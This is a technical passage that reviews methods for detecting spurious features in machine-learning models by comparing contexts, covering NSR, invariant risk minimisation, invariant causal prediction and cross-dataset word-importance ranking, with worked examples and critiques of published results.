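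A split that depends on the label can instead make a core feature look unstable. Suppose a model predicts entailment whenever it finds a matching paraphrase. In source A, it is right about 240 of the 300 examples with the paraphrase and wrong about 60. If its correct predictions form one context and its errors another, the share of these examples labeled entailment is 1 in the first context and 0 in the second. The variance is then 0.25, the highest possible, even though the model used the right feature.

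Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that a few diverse contexts can be more informative than many similar ones. To check for diversity, they suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every context, subtracting the lowest from the highest, and taking the median of these ranges over all features. A median near zero may mean the contexts are too similar. But it would also be near zero if one shortcut's correlation varied a lot while those of most other features were stable, so the largest ranges are worth checking too.

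Two contexts may also be too few to identify the stable set of features. In simulations with two features, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives cases where two different sets of features look stable across two contexts, and a third context rules out one of the sets.

When an analyst constructs the contexts, *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking whether the inputs help predict which context an example came from. At least one feature must have 0.05 nats of mutual information with the context label (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Random halves of a dataset would fail this check, while clusters of the inputs tend to pass because they are built from those inputs. Passing doesn't show that the contexts differ in the shortcut.

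### Ranking words by their importance in two datasets

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021; a different group from the one that built BiasSeeker) applies the cross-context idea to a trained model. It compares how important a word is to the model in each dataset, rather than how often the word occurs with each label. The procedure has three steps.

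1. Extract the important words. A sentiment classifier built on BERT reads every sentence in a dataset. For each word, the procedure records how much attention the last layer pays to it when forming the vector from which the model predicts. It multiplies this attention by the probability of the predicted class, with a minus sign if the prediction is negative. It then averages the results for each word, rescales them over the vocabulary, takes the logarithm, and subtracts λ/log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the word's count and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once loses 1.44λ, and one that occurs 1,000 times loses 0.14λ.

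2. Normalise, subtract and re-rank. The same model reads a second dataset. The importance scores *I* may have different ranges in the two datasets, so the procedure converts them to a scale from 0 to 1 within each, using (*I* − min)/(max − min). It subtracts each word's score in the second dataset from its score in the first and ranks the words by the difference. "Good" should matter in both datasets and fall down the list, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews and rise.

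3. Test the remaining words by substitution. Words such as "delicious" also rise in step 2, because they express real sentiment in restaurant reviews but rarely occur elsewhere. The procedure therefore replaces each candidate with synonyms or close relatives from word embeddings and two knowledge bases, and measures the change in accuracy. If the model relies on a word's meaning, a synonym should work about as well. Words whose replacement makes little difference leave the list. In one negative kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction to positive.

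As published, the first step takes the logarithm of scores that can be negative, so the actual code presumably treats the two classes separately.

Wang and colleagues trained one model on 67,349 sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, and compared SST-2 with Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. They trained another on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen products and compared 10,000 kitchen reviews with 10,000 electronics reviews. For each candidate word, three crowd workers read sample sentences and said whether the word determined the sentiment. A "no" meant the word was a shortcut. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 words that the workers judged to be shortcuts.

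| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Yelp | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Amazon kitchen | 78 | 100 | 100 |

The cross-dataset comparison in step 2 added only 1 shortcut to the top 50 for SST-2, 6 for Yelp and 11 for the kitchen reviews. The substitution test then added another 14, 13 and 0, respectively. How similar the compared datasets are may explain these differences. Reviewers praise films and restaurants in different words, so many genuine sentiment words matter in only one of those datasets. Kitchen and electronics reviews come from the same shop and differ mainly in the product, which leaves words such as "Cuisinart", "Pyrex" and "utensils" at the top of the ranking.

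The human judgments were fairly consistent, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) of 0.72. For a batch of 25 words, workers who saw every sentence containing the word agreed 84% of the time with those who saw five sentences. But workers were asked only whether the word determines the sentiment. The evidence that the model uses the word comes from attention, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect how a model works. Integrated gradients, which measures importance from the model's gradients, gave similar precision in the top 50, with 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp.

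The paper describes the method as not very sensitive to the frequency penalty λ, but raising λ from 4 to 10 replaced 44% of the top 50 words.

They also tested the method on a case with a known answer, a model that uses biographies to distinguish surgeons from other physicians. The dataset's creators had removed about 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians, so gender predicted occupation. Of 12 gendered words that a good model should ignore, six ranked in the method's top ten and nine in its top 50.

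### Tracking a feature's weight over time

When data arrives in order, time can provide the contexts without anyone marking the boundaries between them. *Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020) uses a linear model that learns from one example at a time. A feature's weight *w* should settle if the feature's association with the label is constant, and should track the association if it keeps changing.

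Their method keeps a running mean *u* and a running variance *v* for every weight. When the feature is present in an example, it updates them as follows:

*u*_new = α*u*_old + (1 − α)*w*

*v*_new = β*v*_old + (1 − β)(*w* − *u*_new)(*w* − *u*_old)

Here α and β are close to 1 (0.999 and 0.9999 in the experiment), so old values fade slowly. When the feature is absent, *u* and *v* stay the same. After a warm-up period, the method gradually masks features whose *v* is above average and restores those below it. Some features will be above average even if none is spurious, so *v* is better for ranking features than for deciding which ones are spurious.

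The test task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Javed and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit predicted the label 75% of the time. During training, ink colour predicted it either 80% or 90% of the time, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching between the two rates at each step. After a million steps, they stopped training and tested the model on data where colour was right only 10% of the time. Ordinary online learning scored 85% on data like the training data and 10% on the new data. The model that masked unstable features scored 75% on both, as did invariant risk minimisation, which needed to be told which colour setting each example came from.

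This method depends on the order of the data. When Javed and colleagues stored 500,000 examples and drew from them at random, the variance no longer picked out the colour. Shuffling is routine in machine learning, so an analyst who wants to use this method should keep the timestamps.

### Making contexts from a single dataset

Often there is only one dataset, with no record of sites or dates. Teney and colleagues divide such a dataset using knowledge of what shouldn't affect the answer. They work on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. In the training set, most questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can guess the answer without using the image. In the VQA-CP test set, the most common answer to those questions is "skiing".

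They divide the training questions into groups, either by the 65 question types that come with the dataset or by clustering the questions according to their words, and assign the groups to contexts at random. They then train a shared network with a separate final classifier for each context, and penalise differences between the classifiers' weights. This pushes the network towards features that work the same way in every context.

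On test questions whose answer is not a number or yes/no, ordinary training reached 43.3% accuracy. Splitting the training data into contexts at random gave 43.5%, splitting it by cluster gave 46.4%, and splitting it by question type gave 47.6%. The training procedure therefore barely helped unless the split was meaningful. Accuracy was highest with 15 contexts and fell with more, probably because each context then contained too little varied data.

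Teney and colleagues also tried choosing the groups so that the mix of answers differed as much as possible between contexts, but random assignment worked better. They note that random assignment kept the answers in similar proportions, which fits the earlier example of source C. Treating two existing question-answering datasets as two contexts raised accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% with simple pooling to 63.8%.

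Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, build contexts from a model's errors, but their method requires a related task. Suppose one task is to tell camels from cows in two sets of photographs, and the background predicts the animal more strongly in the first set. A classifier trained on the first set will rely on the background. On the second set, the camels it recognises will tend to be in deserts and the ones it misses will tend to be on grass.

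Bao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two large enough groups of examples with the same label have more similar spurious features if the classifier was right about both groups than if it was right about only one. They use this to train a second network that places examples with similar spurious features close together. They then apply that network to a new task that has only one dataset, such as telling sheep from antelopes. They cluster the network's outputs within each label and train the final classifier to do well on the group where it performs worst. Clustering all the labels together could produce groups that just match the labels.

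This gave an average accuracy of 79.3% over 12 pairs of tasks, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training and 79.6% for a method that was given the spurious feature. The pairs favoured the approach because both tasks had the same kind of spurious feature, such as ink colour or background. A harder test used CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The related task was to detect glasses, with younger and older people as the contexts, and the new task was to detect blond hair. For each of the other 38 attributes, Bao and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of attribute and hair colour where it was lowest. The average was 84.9%, compared with 61.0% for ordinary training.

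They use the related task because they doubt that inputs and labels alone are enough to identify the spurious feature. With coloured digits, as with the bird photographs, which feature is spurious depends on the task. A method that always discards colour can name the digit but not its colour. One such method, EIIL, looks for the division of the data that makes a trained model's associations as unstable as possible. On CelebA, its average was 57.6%, lower than that of ordinary training.

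*ZIN* (2022) also searches for the division that makes the model's features most unstable, but it needs additional information about each example and gives conditions under which the search works.

### Testing transfer in both directions

A coarser comparison is to train a model on each of two datasets and test it on the other. This can show where to look for the feature but doesn't identify it. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports this comparison for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on two pairs of fake-news datasets and one pair of sarcasm datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

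| Trained on | Tested on | Held-out part of training dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | Notri-Fact | 92.9 | 50.1 |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | Ax-to-Grind | 95.3 | 77.3 |
| WELFake (English news) | ISOT | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| ISOT (English news) | WELFake | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | TweetEval Irony | 78.7 | 64.0 |

The Urdu results depend heavily on which dataset the model was trained on. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles fake, although only half of them were. Haroon attributes this to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real ones tend to be brief news reports. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average 160 to 170 words, so a rule that long articles are fake would label nearly all of them fake. A model trained on Notri-Fact can't learn that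 rule, and it transferred much better. Its success also suggests that "fake" means roughly the same thing in both datasets.

The paper's main figure for the failure, a macro F1 of 0.005, is probably a mistake. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro F1 is the average across classes. A model that labels almost everything fake on a balanced dataset has a macro F1 of about 0.34. The published figure matches the F1 for real articles alone.

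Length is a plausible explanation for the Urdu result, but Haroon's check doesn't confirm it. Cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words lowered F1 within that dataset only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model didn't need the full difference in length to do well there. Truncation also left some of that difference, since many fake articles would still have 50 words and the average real one had only 35 to begin with. A better test would be to train on the shortened articles and see whether the model still fails on Notri-Fact, but Haroon doesn't report doing this.

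In the English pair, both directions failed, and length is a weaker explanation. Fake WELFake articles average 893 words and real ones 679, but the average article has 1,127 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model received only the first 256, so much of the difference in length was cut off. Haroon also points to publisher style. All the real articles in ISOT come from the news agency Reuters, so a model can learn to recognise Reuters instead of distinguishing real news from fake.

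The table omits transfer from the tweets to the forum posts because the paper describes it as a collapse in one place and as a run prevented by a technical error in another.

### Labels, topics and shortcuts that datasets share

Labels in separate datasets may not match, which complicates the sarcasm result. One dataset has labels for irony in tweets, while the other has labels for sarcasm in debate posts and counts hyperbole and rhetorical questions as sarcasm. Some of the drop from 78.7% to 64.0% could come from this difference rather than from a shortcut. Mismatched labels can also change a single feature's association. Suppose the annotators of source B had called a paraphrase neutral whenever it lost a detail, and this moved 80 of the 235 entailment examples to neutral. The paraphrase's share for entailment would fall to 0.52 and its variance would rise to 0.020, almost half that of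 "not". Having the same people relabel a sample from both datasets would reveal the mismatch.

Differences in topic can also mislead, because they change how often a feature occurs. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023), in *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness*, rank features by this kind of change alone. They want to detect new kinds of object in images while ignoring new surroundings. For each feature of a pretrained network, they measure the distance between its distributions in every pair of contexts, then average the distances. Discarding the features with the highest averages improved detection by up to 6%.

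The ranking doesn't use labels, and Smeu and colleagues assume that style changes more than content between contexts. Between classification datasets, a word's frequency and its association with a label can change independently. "Not" occurs 300 times in both A and B, so the ranking would score it zero, even though its association with contradiction halves. "Delicious" would score high between restaurant and film reviews, even though it indicates a positive review in both. If a feature is rare in one dataset, the analyst should look for another dataset on a closer topic before drawing a conclusion.

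Comparing datasets does not reveal a shortcut that they all share, which makes it harder to deal with. Javed and colleagues showed this with a version of their method that learns directly from digit images. When the accuracy with which colour predicted the label varied between 76% and 99% during training, the model learned to ignore colour and scored about 69% on both the familiar and the reversed colours. When they fixed that accuracy at 85%, the model scored 84% on the familiar colours and 14% on the reversed ones.

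MultiNLI's two test sets have the same weakness, and adding more genres written under the same instructions wouldn't help. The analyst would need sentence pairs from people who weren't asked to write sentences to fit a given label.

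## Scoring features by how much a trained model's sensitivity varies

Counting works for words, which are either present or absent, but many features are numbers, such as a temperature or the brightness of a scan. An analyst may also have to audit a trained model without retraining it. One option is to change a feature's value, measure how much the model's output changes, and compare the result across contexts. The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR), which dates from July 2026, turns this comparison into a score for each feature, which should be near zero for a core feature and clearly positive for a spurious one.

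### Calculating the ratio

Suppose a model is trained on data from four hospitals to predict the severity of a lung disease from a blood test and the brightness of a chest scan. The blood test is a core feature. Brightness is spurious because it depends on the scanner. The analyst picks hospital 1 as the reference and calculates a feature's NSR in four steps.

1. Take a patient from hospital 2 and record the model's output.
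2. Replace the patient's value for the feature with a random draw from hospital 1, keep everything else the same, and record the new output.
3. Average the absolute change over the patients in hospital 2. This is the model's sensitivity to the feature in that hospital.
4. Repeat for hospitals 3 and 4, then divide the variance of the three sensitivities by the square of their mean.

In symbols, if *x*′ is the example *x* after the replacement and *f* is the model, the sensitivity in context *e* is

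*s*(*e*) = E|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)|

and the score is

NSR = Var[*s*(*e*)] / (Mean[*s*(*e*)])²

where the variance and mean cover every context except the reference. The next table uses invented sensitivities to show why the division matters.

| Feature | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Variance | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test (core) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.0067 | 0.00027 |
| Brightness (spurious) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00027 | 0.30 |

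The variance alone would make the blood test look 25 times less stable than brightness, because the model gives the blood test much more weight. In relative terms, the sensitivity to the blood test varies by only 2% either way, while the sensitivity to brightness grows fivefold. Dividing each variance by the squared mean sensitivity therefore makes brightness the less stable feature.

The division also removes information about how much the feature matters. Brightness would rank first by NSR, although changing it barely affects this model's output, so an analyst should look at the mean sensitivity as well as the ratio.

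### Why a core feature should score zero

The theory behind NSR assumes that each core feature has the same normal distribution in every context, and that the outcome depends on the core features in the same way in every context. It treats a spurious feature as a mixture of core features and noise, plus a shift that differs between contexts. In the example, sicker patients might have brighter scans on every scanner, while each scanner adds its own constant to the brightness.

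If the model is linear and gives the feature a weight *w*, replacing the value *x* with *x*′ changes the output by *w*(*x*′ − *x*). The sensitivity is therefore |*w*| times the average distance between a value from context *e* and a value from the reference. The weight is the same in every context, so it cancels when we divide the variance by the squared mean, and the result depends only on the average distances.

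For a core feature with standard deviation σ, this distance is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, in every context. Its variance is zero, and so is the NSR. For a spurious feature whose mean in context *e* differs from its mean in the reference by *a*, the average distance is

δ(*a*) = (2σ/√π) exp(−*a*²/4σ²) + *a* erf(*a*/2σ)

where erf, the error function, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The distance δ increases with *a*, so the NSR is positive if some contexts are further from the reference than others.

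Because of this cancellation, NSR for a linear model doesn't depend on the weight (unless the weight is zero) or on the labels. It measures how much the feature's distribution shifts, so it would miss "not" in the NLI example for the same reason that the ranking by Smeu and colleagues does.

The coloured digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which follow the same pattern as those of Javed and colleagues, are an even clearer case. The association between colour and label reverses in the test data, but about half the images are red and half green in every context, so a linear model's NSR for colour would be close to zero. A nonlinear model's sensitivity can also depend on the other features of each example, but the calculation still doesn't use the labels.

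NSR's assumptions avoid this problem by linking the two kinds of change. If one hospital's scanner produces brighter images, the same brightness indicates milder disease there than elsewhere, so a rule based on brightness does not transfer. But the correlation between brightness and severity within each hospital stays the same, because adding a constant to a feature doesn't affect its correlations. The diversity check by Zhou and colleagues compares correlations between contexts, so it would find no variation in the data for which NSR works best.

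### When the ratio gives the wrong answer

With two contexts, only one sensitivity is left besides the reference, and the variance of a single number is zero. NSR therefore gives every feature a score of zero, however much the two contexts differ. Using NSR on the two NLI sources would require at least one more source.

The score can also fail with three contexts, if the other two are equally far from the reference. Suppose a spurious feature has a mean of 0 in the reference and means of 1 and −1 in the other two contexts. The sensitivities are then equal, so the score is zero. NSR's developers simulated this case and measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen spurious feature scores higher than a randomly chosen core feature. A random ranking gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.58 with shifts of one standard deviation and fell to 0.32 with shifts of five. Changing the −1 to −0.4 raised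 the AUROC to 1.

This problem arises partly from the choice of reference. If the context with a mean of 1 is the reference instead, the other two lie at distances of 1 and 2, and the score is positive. Under the theory's assumptions, when there are three or more contexts and a feature's mean is not the same in all of them, at least one choice of reference gives a positive score. Repeating the calculation with each context as the reference would therefore guard against the problem with little extra computation.

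Weak shifts are harder to detect. Suppose one context has the same mean as the reference and another differs from it by one standard deviation. The formula for δ then gives an NSR of about 0.011. If the difference is half a standard deviation, the NSR is only 0.0009. For very small shifts, the score falls with the fourth power of the shift, so halving the shift divides the score by 16. Sampling noise soon hides the score as the shift shrinks. In a simulation with five contexts and 2,000 examples, a spurious feature's score rose above the noise only once the largest shift reached about 0.74 standard deviations.

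Features that mix core and spurious information also score low. If a feature is a mixture, with a share α from a core feature and 1 − α from a spurious one, its score falls as α rises. In the developers' simulation, the score was roughly proportional to (1 − α)^2.58 for α between 0 and 0.7, which suggests that an even mixture would score about a sixth as much as a purely spurious feature. The developers conclude that it would score a sixteenth as much, because the score falls with the fourth power of 1 − α as α approaches 1. But the fourth power applies only when α is so close to 1 that 5,000 examples were too few to measure the score.

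Finally, a core feature gets a positive score if its own distribution changes. For example, one hospital may treat older or sicker patients, which changes the typical blood test result but not what the result indicates. The developers acknowledge that NSR isn't suitable for such data. This kind of change is common. The labels could help distinguish it from a spurious shift, but the calculation doesn't use them.

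### Invariant risk minimisation

A small example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* has this problem and shows how a method that uses the outcome can avoid it. A core feature *x*₁ has mean 0 and variance σ². The outcome *y* is *x*₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a spurious feature *x*₂ is *y* plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one context and 20 in the other. The table gives the coefficients of a least-squares regression in each context.

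| Regression of *y* on | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| both: coefficient of *x*₁ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| both: coefficient of *x*₂ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

A model trained in the ordinary way would rely mostly on *x*₂, because *x*₂ follows the outcome closely. Only the regression on *x*₁ alone has the same coefficient in both contexts.

NSR gives the wrong result on this example. It requires a third context, so we set σ² to 30 there and use the first context as the reference. For a linear model, the score is then 0.0052 for the core feature and 0.0049 for the spurious one. The spread of both features grows with σ², and that of *x*₁ grows slightly faster in relative terms.

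Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a new model to use only what predicts the outcome in the same way everywhere. The aim is an internal representation of the input for which a single final classifier is the best choice in every context. Searching for one directly is difficult because each candidate representation needs its own best classifier in each context. The practical version therefore trains a model Φ to minimise

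Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ(d*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²]

Here *R*ₑ is the average error in context *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies the model's output. If the derivative is zero, making the output slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error in that context. The penalty is therefore zero only when the model is correctly scaled for every context, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

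In the example, a model that outputs *x*₁ has a derivative of 0 in both contexts. A model that outputs *x*₂ has a derivative of 2 in both, so its penalty is 4λ in each. Multiplying its output by 0.952 would remove the penalty in the first context but not in the second. IRM can therefore reject *x*₂ even though the distribution of *x*₁ changes.

IRM detects shortcuts less directly than a score does, because it produces a model and the analyst has to work out which features that model stopped using. Its guarantee covers only linear representations and requires more contexts as the number of features grows. The experiments were more encouraging, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* states that two contexts are often enough.

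### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction, described in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), tests sets of features instead of training a new model. If a set contains all the direct causes of an outcome, the outcome depends on that set in the same way in every context, provided that nothing intervenes on the outcome itself. The method therefore tests every possible set of features, including the empty set, for this consistency.

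In the faster of the method's two versions, the analyst fits one linear regression to all the data, using only the features in the set. The regression's errors should then have the same mean and variance in every context. A t-test compares the means, an F-test compares the variances, and a Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of contexts. The method rejects a set if either difference is too large to be due to chance. It then reports only the features that appear in every set it did not reject.

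Because of this last step, if the assumptions hold and the test level is 5%, the probability of reporting any feature that isn't a cause is at most 5%. But the list may be short or empty. With only one context, there are no differences between contexts to detect, so even the empty set passes and the method reports nothing. With unlimited data, adding contexts can increase the number of causes the method identifies but can't reduce it. Because the method can miss causes, a feature's absence from the list is not evidence that it is spurious. In simulations reported in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, invariant causal prediction left out most of the true causes.

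It also has two practical limits. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so 12 features give 4,096 sets. The method also requires the noise in the outcome to be the same in every context. In the example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, the noise has a variance of 10 in one context and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test would reject even the correct set.

NSR, IRM and invariant causal prediction all treat core features as causes of the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for predicting disease severity but fits image classification less well, because a bird's species determines its appearance.

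### Two shift schedules

The NSR paper argues that NSR and IRM each detect spurious features that the other misses. It tests this with two sets of shifts in a spurious feature's mean, using the third context as the reference. The table gives each score's AUROC, averaged over 50 runs.

| Means in the three contexts | Distances from the reference | NSR | IRM-style score | Invariant-causal-prediction-style score |
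|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

In the first schedule, the distances from the reference are equal, so NSR does no better than chance. The IRM-style score depends on how much the squares of the means vary, and here they do vary (1, 1 and 0). In the second schedule, the distances differ but the squares are all 1, so in theory the IRM-style score should be useless. The developers attribute its result of 0.87 to sampling noise that happens to affect core and spurious features differently. The third score should detect both schedules, but three contexts are too few to estimate it well.

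The comparison is weaker than it looks because the second and third scores are simplifications. For each feature, the IRM-style score calculates the derivative from the IRM penalty in each context and uses the variance of these derivatives, whereas the published penalty squares the derivatives. In the earlier example, the derivative for *x*₂ is 2 in every context. The variance is zero, so the simplified score would treat *x*₂ as core, while the published penalty penalizes it.

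Similarly, the last column uses only the variance of the intercept in a regression on one feature, whereas Peters and colleagues test whole sets of features and also compare the coefficients or the errors. The table therefore shows that three single-feature scores respond to different patterns of shifts, but not which spurious features the full methods would miss.

### Synthetic and real results

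On synthetic data that satisfied its assumptions, NSR ranked every spurious feature above every core feature when there were at least five contexts and shifts of at least one standard deviation, even with the smallest sample size of 200. This confirms that the mathematics is right, but the data had been generated so that only the spurious features shifted.

The developers also applied NSR to five kinds of model, including linear regression, random forests and a small neural network. The AUROC was at least 0.992 for each, and the five rankings agreed moderately, with a Kendall's τ between 0.53 and 0.61. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With four core and four spurious features, 16 of the 28 pairs contain one of each. Two rankings that agreed on those 16 pairs and were unrelated on the other 12 would have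 an average τ of 16/28, or 0.57. So the models agreed on which features were spurious but agreed little on the order within each group. For the linear models at least, this agreement reflects the data more than the models, since the weights cancel.

Two real datasets provide a better test. The first has 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals, with 12 features. The developers count eight as core, including temperature, humidity, the hour and whether it is a working day, and count the season, month, weekday and year as spurious. The second has 6,497 wines with quality ratings and 11 chemical features, and they count six of these features as core. They rank the features from lowest to highest NSR and report the share of the first seven that are core.

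| Ranking | Bike rentals | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| NSR, linear model | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| NSR, permutation importance | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| NSR, SHAP values | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| NSR, the three rankings combined | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Size of weights in a LASSO regression | 0.58 | – |
| Random order (expected) | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Permutation importance measures how much a model depends on a feature by shuffling that feature's values. SHAP divides each prediction into contributions from the features. LASSO is a linear regression that shrinks small weights to zero, and its ranking of features ignores the contexts.

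The last row is a simple calculation of the average precision a random order would have. Eight of the 12 bike features are core, so the figure is 8/12, or 0.67. On the wine data it is 6/11, or 0.55. NSR's best results are only 0.08 and 0.02 higher, respectively, and two of the four wine results are below chance. LASSO is also below chance on the bike data, so beating it there is weak evidence for NSR.

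The developers describe the precision of 0.75 as six of the eight core features ranking in the top seven, but that would be a precision of 6/7, or 0.86. They also report an F1 score of 0.70, which combines precision with the share of core features found. This score matches an average of 5.25 core features in the top seven, so the 0.75 is probably an average over several runs. A random order would put an average of 4.67 there. Even if there had been six, a random order does at least that well about 15% of the time.

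A second result on the bike data is inconsistent. To decide which scores are high enough to flag, the developers shuffle the context labels many times, recalculate NSR, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a level of 0.10. They report 10 of 12 features correct, with four false negatives and no false positives, but four errors would leave only eight correct. A false negative should be a spurious feature that the test missed. There are only four spurious features, so on this reading the test flagged nothing, and the eight features it got right are the eight core ones.

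The contexts also violate NSR's main assumption. The bike data is split by month into five groups, and the average temperature differs between the groups by 6.2 to 9.4 °C. Temperature is a core feature, so its distribution should have stayed the same. The wine data is split by wine type and density, although density is itself one of the features. In both cases, the split determines some of the shifts regardless of the model. Some of the labels given to features are also debatable. For instance, whether a day is a working day counts as core, but the day of the week counts as spurious.

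The best bike results also depended on choosing the right model. The SHAP version used a random forest tuned to explain about 75% of the variance within each context. With a forest that explained 95%, the method's precision was 0.66, no better than chance. The permutation version trained a separate forest in each context. An analyst auditing one existing model can't tune it this way or train a new one for each context. NSR is therefore a reasonable way to find features whose distributions shift, but the published results are weak evidence that it can separate spurious features from core ones in real data.

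### When more data cannot help

Every method in this section needs contexts that differ in the right way. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave a mathematical condition for this. In their model, the outcome *y* depends on the core features in the same way in every context, and each spurious feature is *y* times a strength μ, plus noise. The strength can change between contexts.

If the strengths are the same in every context, the features and the outcome have the same joint distribution in each. Rules based on the spurious features are then as stable as rules based on the core features, so no amount of data from these contexts can identify the core features by their stability. This problem arises with shortcuts that all the datasets share, such as those in MultiNLI's two test sets.

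Peters and colleagues make the same point about identical contexts. If such a cue also predicts the label perfectly, human judgement may be the only way to tell that it is spurious.

Some variation isn't always enough either, because a combination of spurious features can stay stable while each feature varies. Suppose two spurious features have strengths of 1 and 0.5 in one context, and 2 and 1.5 in another. Checking each feature separately would find both, since their associations with *y* change. But their difference is 0.5*y* plus noise in both contexts, so a method that searches for stable combinations could accept it as a core feature. A third context in which the two strengths changed by different amounts would expose it.

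Zhou and colleagues prove that, apart from rare coincidences, the core features are identifiable if the changes in strength cover every possible combination of spurious features. This requires at least one more context than there are independent spurious features, so 10 such features would need at least 11 contexts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer contexts may be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

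They also estimate how much data the search needs. Let *d* be the number of features, *k* the number of core features, *E* the number of contexts, and γ a measure of how far apart the contexts are in their spurious features. The critical number of examples per context is proportional to

*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ²)

Multiplying by *E* gives the total number of examples required, which depends on γ but not on the number of contexts. Adding more contexts of the same kind therefore only reduces the number of examples needed from each. Doubling γ divides the total by four, and as γ approaches zero, the total grows without limit. The formula assumes linear relationships, normal distributions and contexts that vary in every spurious direction, so it is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for choosing a sample size.

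In synthetic tests, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features that the search found from 20% to 100%. The default setup had four core features among 20, so random guessing would find 20% of them. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised the share less, from 70% to 100%.

The results on images support the theory less clearly. Using 2,000 coloured digits, Zhou and colleagues compared training contexts with the same colour–label association with contexts where that association differed strongly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

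| Training method | Same association | Different associations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54 | 76 |
| IRM | 61 | 84 |

More diverse contexts improved IRM by 23 points, but they also improved ordinary training, which ignores the contexts, by 22. IRM was also 7 points better than ordinary training when the contexts were the same, although in theory it can learn nothing from them in that case. So most of the improvement probably has a cause other than diversity, such as a weaker overall association between colour and label. For CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting was simply one with a weaker spurious correlation, so those results can't separate the two explanations.

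Even when the data contain enough information, finding the core features can take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where an exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that succeeded with that many would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Real datasets may be easier, especially if a few spurious features vary strongly.

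For a neural network, they suggest applying their diversity check to the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained model. If the median range of correlations is small, they recommend collecting data from more varied contexts before collecting more of the same. The model should not already have been trained with IRM, because the measure fell from 0.040 to 0.011 during such training as the network learned to ignore colour. A small positive value also doesn't prove that the contexts are diverse. For the coloured digits, the measure was 0.12 even when all the contexts had the same association, compared with 0.45 when they differed strongly.

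## Finding shortcuts in the hidden units of image classifiers

A trained image classifier can supply candidate features to score. Single pixels mean too little to serve as features, and nobody can guess every cue in a million pictures in advance. The network's last hidden layer reduces each image to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, one per unit, and many of these units respond to something a person can recognise, such as water or flowers.

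### From a hidden unit to a candidate feature

The network's final layer calculates a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The score for class *k* is

*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ φⱼ(*x*) + *b*ₖ

where φⱼ(*x*) is the activation of unit *j* on image *x*, *w*ₖⱼ is the weight of the connection from that unit to the class, and *b*ₖ is a constant. Each unit therefore contributes *w*ₖⱼφⱼ(*x*). Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, average this contribution over the training images that the network assigns to class *k*, and select the five units with the highest averages. For example, a unit with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, so it ranks above one with a mean activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, which contributes 0.4.

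They decided against selecting the units most closely associated with errors, because a network may classify every image correctly using a spurious feature, leaving no errors to analyse.

However, their average covers only one class at a time. A unit that added 0.6 to every class's score would rank high for all of them without changing any prediction, like the word "the" in source A. Comparing each unit's contributions across classes would exclude it.

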